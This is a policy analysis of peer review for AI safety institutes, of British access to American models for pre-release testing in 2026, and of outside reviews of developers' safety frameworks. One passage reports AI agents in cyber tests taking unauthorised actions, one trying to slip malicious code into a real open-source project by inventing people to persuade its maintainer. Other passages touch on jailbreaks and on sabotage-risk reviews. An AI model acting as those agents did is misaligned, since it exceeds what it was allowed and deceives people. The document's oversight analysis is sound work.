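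Three of the six rows are empty for the British, American and Japanese institutes. Their only strong match is safety assessment, and even there they need the developer's consent to test a closed model before release. In May 2026, for example, CAISI signed agreements for such testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026). If a company withholds information, CAISI can only stop testing or publish that it had no access, whereas a nuclear regulator can refuse a licence.

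An IRRS team can address recommendations to the government as well as the regulator, so it can sometimes review a module even when the regulator lacks the relevant power. A similar team for AI could point out that nobody in the country had authority to stop the release of a dangerous model. But GSR Part 1, the main IRRS standard, requires governments to establish a regulator with legal authority, and no international text requires that for AI. The United States would probably not accept such a text. Without that requirement, reviewers would have to leave the three rows empty.

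They would still have other things to examine, because only seven of the 21 requirements for regulators in GSR Part 1 concern licensing, inspection and enforcement. Others cover independence, staffing, management, consistent decisions and communication with the public, which matter even to an institute that only runs tests. The IRRS module on international cooperation also has an obvious counterpart in the Network. Emergency response is harder to match to an institute's work because other agencies may lead it, as in Australia's plan for incident reports.

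The EU AI Office could host a review much closer to a full IRRS mission, but it would have trouble finding peers. Staff from the other institutes could assess its testing, but they have never fined an AI developer or ordered one to hand over documents. For the modules on enforcement, it would need reviewers from data protection or medicines regulators, who might know little about AI.

### An illustration: ten days at one institute

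The following review is hypothetical. The host institute has no legal powers and tests models under agreements with three developers. It asks for the review and sends its self-assessment to the reviewers two months before the visit. Eight reviewers from five other institutes then spend ten working days there.

| Day | Subject | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mandate | Read the documents that established the institute, and ask who sets its priorities and who could close it |
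| 2 | Independence from developers | Check staff members' previous jobs and shareholdings, gifts of computing time, and any right a developer has to delay or change a report |
| 3 | Access agreements | Compare what each developer promised with what it delivered, then interview the developers without the institute's staff present |
| 4–6 | Test methods | Choose two finished evaluations, read the transcripts, watch staff run a test and repeat part of it |
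| 7 | Security | Trace who can reach unreleased models and dangerous test questions, and check how the institute isolates agents |
| 8 | Disclosure | Compare internal results with what the institute published and what it told ministers |
| 9 | Draft report | Give the host the draft and receive its comments |
| 10 | Closing meeting | Present the findings to the institute and its minister |

Test methods get the most time because the first joint test showed the institutes how much a small setting can affect results. The reviewers would need the developer's permission to repeat an evaluation of a closed model. If the developer refused, they could run the institute's test on an open model, as the Network usually did in its joint exercises. This would reveal faults in the code and the scoring, but not whether the institute had tested the closed model properly.

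Suppose the reviewers find a problem on day 8. In the IRRS format, their finding might look like this:

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Observation | Four of the institute's last six reports on hacking give a success rate without mentioning the model's safeguards. Internal records show that the developers had supplied versions with reduced safeguards. |
| Basis | An institute that publishes a test result shall state which version of the model it tested, whether the safeguards were on, and who chose that configuration. |
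| Recommendation | The institute should add this information to the four reports and include it in all future ones. |

The clause in the second row does not exist. Under the closest clause in the Network's guidance, evaluators "should document whether model safeguards are enabled or disabled" and justify the choice. An institute could comply by recording this in an internal file. Most serious hacking tests are also agentic, and the guidance excludes agentic tests from its main scope, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. The reviewers could therefore make only a suggestion, and the host could reasonably reply that the text did not apply.

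A finding on independence would have even less support, because the guidance has no rule about it. The reviewers might want a clause forbidding any agreement that lets a developer block an institute's conclusions. GSR Part 1 protects nuclear regulators from comparable pressure, but those regulators have legal powers. An institute that depends on voluntary access could lose that access by insisting on such a clause. A more realistic first requirement would be to disclose in the published report any right the developer has to block conclusions, as METR did in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

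### The shortage of qualified peers

The third joint test was the largest the Network had run, and Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors, many of them translators and language specialists. If all ten members hosted a review every two years, with teams of eight, the institutes would have to supply 40 reviewers a year, more than half as many people as contributed to the test. The IRRS's ten-year interval would require only eight reviewers a year but would be far too long for AI.

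Besides technical skill, reviewers would need to be able to read contracts, judge computer security and understand how a government department works. Few institutes have staff to spare. France's institute has written advice for the Network on what to test when time, access and expertise are short. In UK AISI's summary, the advice is to start from the decision that the results will inform.

Smaller reviews would help, because a team of three could examine a single topic, such as disclosure or the grading of agentic tests, in a week. The institutes could also borrow experts from universities, non-profit evaluators and cybersecurity agencies, though the team would then lose some of the authority that comes from doing the same job as the host. Even with outside reviewers, the group of institutes would remain small, and two institutes that expected to review each other in successive years might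 hesitate to criticise each other. The IRRS reduces this risk by drawing on many more countries.

### Secrecy about tests

Reviewers cannot judge a test without seeing it, but institutes have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A set of questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one. Developers might also, deliberately or not, train a model on leaked questions, which would make its next score meaningless. Canada's institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure". According to UK AISI, this means withholding sensitive material such as data for cyber and biological tests and successful ways of getting round safeguards.

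This works well for the public but leaves open what foreign reviewers may see. An AI review could copy the IRRS's confidentiality agreements and confidential annex, but intelligence would be a greater obstacle. Britain and Canada plan to use the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, for sensitive reporting on AI. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to that alliance, so a reviewer from Kenya or France might have to leave the room when the discussion turned to the most dangerous capabilities.

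The reviewers could sometimes check the process without seeing the questions. They could ask whether independent biologists had checked a test, whether staff had kept the questions away from developers, and whether the institute had repeated the runs. They would have to take the quality of the questions on trust, and they should admit this in the report.

### China's absence

China is not a member of the Network, although its companies develop some of the most capable open models. The institutes have still tested models in Chinese languages. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses in the second exercise, and Australia's ran its own tests in Mandarin. Experts in mainland China or Hong Kong might have judged some of those responses differently, much as the Canadians did with *The Waste Land*.

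Nuclear safety shows that countries can take part in peer review without belonging to the same political group. China hosted an IRRS mission in 2010 and a follow-up in 2016, under the same standards as the United States. Those standards came from the IAEA, to which both countries belong. The Network's guidance came from ten members, and China was not one of them. A Chinese institute might choose to adopt parts of that guidance, but it would have little reason to let foreigners judge its work by rules that China had no part in writing.

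Full Chinese membership might weaken the technical exchange that the Network does best. The American and British institutes would probably share less about hacking and biological tests if Chinese officials were present, and China would have similar concerns about its own work. It is also unclear which body would represent China, because its AI Safety and Development Association is a group of research organisations, not a single government institute.

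A narrower arrangement looks more practical. The first two exercises used only open models and largely public tests, so a Chinese institute could have taken part without seeing anything secret. The Network could invite one to join a similar exercise and comment on the resulting guidance, while limiting reviews of security and dangerous capabilities to members that already share such information. China would then at least have helped write some of the clauses that a later review might use.

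### The British-Canadian plan

Britain and Canada, which first agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety in May 2024, renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026. The new text, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), covers compatible security standards, better information sharing, and wider technical cooperation. The technical cooperation includes regular exchanges on evaluation methods and a commitment to explore "staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". The text sets no dates or numbers, and the commitment to explore these activities doesn't oblige either government to carry them out.

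Staff exchanges would address the shortage of peers more directly than another joint test. Someone from the Canadian institute who spent six months at UK AISI would see how it negotiates access, decides what to publish and handles developers' objections, which test scores don't show. The two institutes already have ways to share sensitive material, so the visitor could see more than an ordinary reviewer. Exchanges would also train people who could later join review teams elsewhere, as IRRS reviewers do.

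The two institutes could then use their coordinated evaluations to test a small part of the review model. Each could let the other read the records of one finished evaluation, write an assessment of how well it followed the Network's guidance, and return a year later to check what had changed. Because the two governments are close allies, a favourable report would carry little weight with outsiders. Adding a reviewer from a member outside the Five Eyes, such as Japan or Singapore, would make the report more credible but limit what the team could see.

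Japan may be willing to take part in peer review. In November 2026 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges between countries on assessing risks and pointed to the expertise of Japan's institute, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). She added that states could choose different ways to monitor models. An IRRS-style review could accommodate those differences if the governments first agreed on what the monitoring should achieve.

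## Who consents to a review: British testing of American models in 2026

Even institutes that trust each other can exchange only what developers let them see. For UK AISI, the most important developers are American companies. In September 2026, newspapers reported that the White House had asked two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, to withhold new models from British testers. By mid-October the institute was testing the latest models again, but its access now plainly depended on a foreign government as well as the companies.

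### Testing by agreement

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The government has shown little enthusiasm for such a law. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

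Voluntary access has sometimes been extensive. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, and information about its internal security (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). It said the researchers had looked for ways around early safeguards and that it had changed its defences in response.

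In April 2026, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, according to the think tank CEPA. The institute published its evaluation within a week. The government is less open about which models it can access and when. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined in January to give "a running commentary".

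### The June directive

The American government had shown in June how quickly it could cut off foreign access to American models. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a more tightly controlled version. Three days later the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

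Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

The company is the main source for the reasons behind the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic considered the problem minor and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a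 transparent legal process based on technical facts, and it did not think the order had followed one.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that act, the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It has often done so for semiconductor sales to China, but never with an order this broad.

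Read literally, the order also covered the British testers, most of whom are foreign nationals under American law. UK AISI had already tested both models before their release, as a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June. But reviewers would have had to wait to repeat a test or check whether Anthropic had fixed a weakness.

Ten days before the directive, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the order allows the US government to preview the most capable models, on a voluntary basis, before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models are covered. Foreign testers therefore had reason to expect later access to some models, though they could not know which ones.

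### September and October

Anthropic released its next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let UK AISI test it before release, although American organisations had access. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

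UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He also wrote that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm the committee's request for a meeting.

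De Zoete's explanation does not settle why Anthropic left Britain out. Ticong points out that Mythos 5 was also limited to selected American organisations after a US government review, yet UK AISI tested it. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the report, attributes it to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, neither of whom Politico named. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first. Mint's *White House wants US government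 review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* also quotes the official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the White House must have reviewed Astra unusually early or made an exception for it.

A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Nobody confirmed it on the record. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the British government said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

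Accounts of the reversal come from a similar mix of sources. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, Narayan said publicly that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and spoke of having worked with the Americans to "retain" access. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access.

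The withholding of Mythos 5.1 is therefore well established, while the evidence for the wider request is matching accounts from several unnamed officials. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption could have been longer or shorter. Narayan's example is weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic because Gemini belongs to Google, which the September reports did not name as a recipient of the request.

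The best evidence about OpenAI came in December, when UK AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one it had tested before the reported request. The model took just over five hours to complete a simulated attack that the institute had spent five months building, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute ran the test without the model's usual safeguards against hacking, which normally requires the developer's help. It plans to give the same test to other companies' models, and will need those companies to agree too.

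### Whose consent counts

An IRRS mission begins with one decision, a government's invitation to the review team. That government is also responsible for nuclear safety in its territory, and the operators it licenses have strong reasons to cooperate. British testing of an American model, by contrast, requires the agreement of a company that Britain does not license, and the US government can persuade or order that company to refuse.

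The funding differs too. The British government allotted UK AISI £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*.

| | IRRS mission | UK AISI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The host government | UK AISI, under a voluntary agreement with the developer |
| Who can refuse | The host government, by not asking; the IAEA can also postpone | The developer, sometimes at its home government's request or on its orders |
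| Who pays | The host pays the team's travel costs | The British government funds the institute |
| Who sees the report | The host, the team and IAEA staff; after 90 days the public, unless the host objects | The institute shares findings with the developer and publishes some of them |

Public funding helps keep UK AISI independent, since it does not need fees from the companies it tests. However, it depends on those companies for access to their models, which gives them a different kind of influence. A company that disliked an evaluation could decline the next without breaking any rule.

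Countries that only use a model have the weakest position. A country that buys a foreign reactor licenses and regulates it at home, so it can invite an IRRS team to review its regulation. A government whose country's banks and hospitals rely on an American AI model has no comparable role. It may not know which version they are using, and it cannot invite reviewers into a company in California. After the June directive, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* made the similar point that decisions abroad had quickly changed what was available in Britain, even though Britain has one of the best testing bodies in the world.

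Open models reduce the dependence on developers' consent, because anyone can download and test them. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that lost access to closed models could therefore still learn roughly what the best models could do a few months before. That would help it warn companies about new kinds of attack, but it would learn this too late to change the closed models before release, and it would learn nothing about how their developers make decisions.

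### Reasons for refusing and the replies

The American official justified the delay by saying that the United States should secure its own systems before sharing a model that might be able to attack them. This concern is reasonable for a model with strong hacking skills, because sharing it with even a friendly government also hands over a possible weapon. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software as American ones, so a delay that protects one country can leave the other unprepared when the model is released. A fixed head start of, say, two weeks would meet most of the American concern and still leave time for British tests before release, whereas an open-ended request gives British testers no date to plan around.

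Developers can object that every additional tester increases the risk of theft. Hackers using AI have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. But the models may not be much safer with their developers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, said that leading AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). His warning supports letting foreign reviewers test models on the developer's own systems, but not storing copies in more places.

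Testing can also cause harm. IRRS missions carry little of this risk because their reviewers watch a nuclear regulator's inspectors at work but never operate the reactor. In August 2026, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

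UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened them. There is no public evidence that this incident led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 a few weeks later, but the incident gave developers a legitimate reason to demand better containment before agreeing to a test. The institutes could meet that demand by writing the necessary precautions into their access agreements.

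Trade secrets are harder to deal with. An AI institute can offer the same confidentiality terms as an IRRS team, and Anthropic's earlier cooperation suggests that developers will sometimes accept them. But RUSI found that outside evaluators have no shared understanding of "sufficient" access, so each company can define it in its own favour.

Export control is different because a developer cannot waive it. If the Commerce Department requires a licence, the company needs one however much it trusts the testers. The department could also use this power to make testing more secure. It could license named institutes in allied countries in advance, provided they follow agreed security rules, and exempt them from any later suspension unless it gave written reasons. Britain has so far relied on diplomacy. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that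 Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III helped secure the October breakthrough. He admitted that a country dependent on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

An agreed standard would also help the companies. According to RUSI, each developer now negotiates access alone, and a company in dispute with Washington has little power to resist. The US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February. A company could refuse an improper request more easily if it could cite rules that its competitors and several governments had accepted.

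### The EU's powers to demand access

European law removes the developer's right to refuse. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information about a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, demand the access it needs and appoint independent experts to do the work. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since August 2026.

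The AI Office has started with its milder power, sending developers its first requests for information, which Mätzler discusses in the article mentioned earlier. The answers can show whether a developer has followed its own safety framework and kept proper records. They cannot replace an independent test, because the developer chooses how to describe what it did.

Legal power can also make companies less forthcoming. RUSI reported in June that developers were reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company might show UK AISI an embarrassing early result to get help with it, but would hesitate to show the same result to an office that could fine it. The nuclear system reduces this problem by keeping the visiting team separate from the authorities that can punish an operator. The EU could try something similar by appointing outside experts to write an advisory report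 and limiting how much of it the Commission could use as evidence. But the EU could hardly promise to ignore a serious danger the experts found.

Conflicting American and European orders would be a harder problem. Another directive like the one in June could forbid a company to give foreign nationals access to a model that the Commission had demanded to evaluate. The EU could fine the company or keep the model off its market, but neither would let the experts test it. In June, Anthropic obeyed an American order it considered mistaken, and cut off all its customers worldwide to do so. A European fine seems unlikely to have changed that decision.

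### Review as a condition of sale

Governments could instead make review a condition of selling a model in their countries. On 16 June, a member of the House of Lords proposed a strong version, in which UK AISI would have legal power to delay or prevent a launch. The member claimed that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister neither confirmed nor denied the claim, and again argued that regulators of individual sectors were best placed to manage the risks, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

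Anthropic had said publicly that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that no tester had found a method that defeated the safeguards across a wide range of cyber tasks. Both statements could be true even if the institute had found narrower weaknesses. Officials with the power to block launches would therefore need a rule about which weaknesses were serious enough to justify a block. Without one, they could stop almost any model, which was Anthropic's complaint about the June directive.

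A milder condition would require developers to host a review and publish the report, but not to pass any test. The EU's reviews of nuclear regulators, held every ten years, are a precedent, since they are compulsory but their recommendations are not binding. Compulsory reviews would be somewhat less open than invited ones, but they would still be an improvement for countries that now have no way to invite reviewers.

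The condition would work only in a market that developers were unwilling to lose. The EU might be large enough, but in Britain a company could delay its release, and British customers might then blame their own government. Several countries could increase their influence by accepting one another's reviews, which would also spare developers repeating the same tests for each country. Members of the Network could do this without the United States, but American companies make most of the models that the others want to examine. The US government might well object, since Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

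Open models would create another gap, since users can download them without buying anything from the developer. If the condition delayed closed models or made them more expensive, some customers would switch to open models that nobody had reviewed. Governments would need to arrange tests of the most popular open models themselves, which they can do without permission.

Public purchasing may be the easiest place to start. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI could help set requirements for AI assurance (independent checks on AI systems) in government procurement and critical infrastructure. Ministers could add a clause to large contracts requiring the supplier to let the institute test each major new version, and to notify the customer if another government prevented it. The clause would cover only models that the state bought and could not overrule an American export order, but the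 government would learn of a blocked test from its supplier rather than from the press.

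## Outside reviews of developers' safety frameworks

When a government institute tests a model, it learns what the model can do, but much less about how the developer will respond to the results. The developer's safety framework describes that response, and outsiders review frameworks in several ways. Academics and campaigners grade the published documents, specialists examine a company's risk reports at its invitation, and some American lawmakers now want auditors to check developers every year.

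### What the frameworks contain

In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the frameworks of 12 companies and counted how many included each of nine elements. It is the latest edition of a comparison that METR began in 2024.

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Protections against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Oversight of the framework, internal or external | 12 |
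| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security to stop theft of the model's files | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out the model's full abilities | 7 |

All 12 companies promise protections, oversight and updates, perhaps because such promises can be very general. Five do not mention drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, although a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model appear to be below the threshold.

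The comparison records whether a framework includes an element, which is little evidence of the element's quality. Besides having different thresholds, the frameworks cover different dangers. The comparison counts both Google DeepMind's and Cohere's as having protections for released models, although Google DeepMind's covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and misaligned models, while Cohere's is mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

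### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies from A to F twice a year. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation.

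| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a research non-profit that publishes its own ratings of frameworks and last updated them in July 2026. They measure how well a company identifies risks, turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, reduces risks, and assigns responsibility for managing them. The institute's panel did its own scoring, but SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind its ratings, so agreement between the two sets of ratings only weakly confirms either one.

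The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies say and that it struggles to distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little. Its panel also had no fixed weights for the indicators. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks, but both received a D- because the graders gave them some credit for China's regulations. DeepSeek received an F, although it is subject to the same regulations.

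Two of the indicators measure cooperation with the institute itself. One is whether a company answered the survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence that the institute had organised. A company could reasonably object to both. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing response is unlikely to be the whole reason, because reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

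Even so, the Index gives outsiders information they could not easily assemble themselves, and it covers companies that would never invite a reviewer. Some of its advice is also specific. It recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it criticizes Google DeepMind for leaving unclear which internal body could halt a release against its executives' wishes.

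### Invited reviews of risk reports

Anthropic argues in published reports that the danger from its models is low. METR first reviewed one of these reports as a pilot, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another report twice, before and after Anthropic revised it. For the March review, Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had withheld from the public, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

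A third review, published in May, gives the clearest picture of the process. It concerned Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the company's tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

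METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability option was "less than 50 per cent", so an answer from someone who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low. The questions were in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged reassuring answers. Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, and one never directly answered the question, so the claim about all 16 was inaccurate.

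METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR argued that progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction.

METR rated its objections as minor, significant or critical, and used "critical" only for problems serious enough to make it reject the main conclusion. It found no critical problems. It accepted that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone (METR, 2026).

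Anthropic was expected to correct the statement about the 16 employees, so METR published two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction. The second review contained four significant and three minor objections, one fewer of each than the first.

METR learned of the error about the survey from private correspondence with Anthropic, so a panel working from public documents could not have found it. In return, Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It used neither power, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic still had a veto over a lighter October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic again removed nothing.

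### When the host owns the standard

An IRRS team can cite the IAEA's requirements, but METR had to assess Anthropic against the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy and METR's view of what counts as good evidence. The policy's recent history shows how weak a standard is when the organization under review can change it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

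Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those that had paused would lose their ability to do useful safety research. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, who quotes the company as later saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying Mythos and strictly filtering biological questions.

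The argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company might achieve very little. But it does not justify letting the company that would lose money by pausing decide whether its own lead is large enough. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, one of whose reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". METR had credited eight companies, including these three and Anthropic, with conditions for halting development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

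Because of the change, a reviewer could find that the same conduct broke the policy in January and complied with it in March. Britain, by contrast, could not have rewritten the IAEA's requirements between its 2019 IRRS mission and the 2024 follow-up. The Index did not clearly reflect the change. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after it because the framework is only one part of the average.

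Anthropic has kept revising the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules for redacting and reviewing the reports, since the previous report. Frequent revision is sensible, but Anthropic both revises the thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

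A disagreement in November over whether Anthropic's models had crossed one of its safety thresholds shows why outside reviews matter. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's threshold for AI research as the point where its models speed up the work enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity within its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

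METR's best guess, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was also that by October Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the range extends well to both sides of it. A standard written by someone else could at least specify which tests to use and which earlier period to compare with. If Anthropic compared each year only with the year before, steady acceleration would look much smaller.

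Reviewers could reduce the problem without waiting for an international standard. They could use the version of the policy in force at the start of a review through the follow-up, even if the company has since adopted a weaker one. They could also publish a short list of rules and ask several developers to accept it before any of them knows the results. The EU Code already provides a few clauses that no single company controls, such as its requirement that risk tiers be measurable.

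### Audits by law or by promise

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they set and assess their thresholds, and comply with it. A developer that violates its own framework can therefore be breaking the law, but the legislature left developers to choose the thresholds.

California adopted laws on AI auditors in 2026, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, and the US federal FRONTIER Act has a provision on independent verification. A major advantage of a legally required audit over an invited review is that a company expecting a bad result cannot decline it.

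Outside audits may not solve the problem that developers write their own standards. If auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own framework, a vague framework will be easier to satisfy than a precise one. Such an audit would have been easier for Anthropic to pass after it dropped its pledge to pause. Public grades could partly offset the incentive to write weak frameworks, since graders can mark a company down for promising too little.

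Congress could also override state laws. A leaked draft bill by Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of them with federal rules. thezvi judged the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026. Its promises cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but no court can enforce them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the accord to the company's plans to work with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's team has begun to receive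 access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, investigate and publish. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

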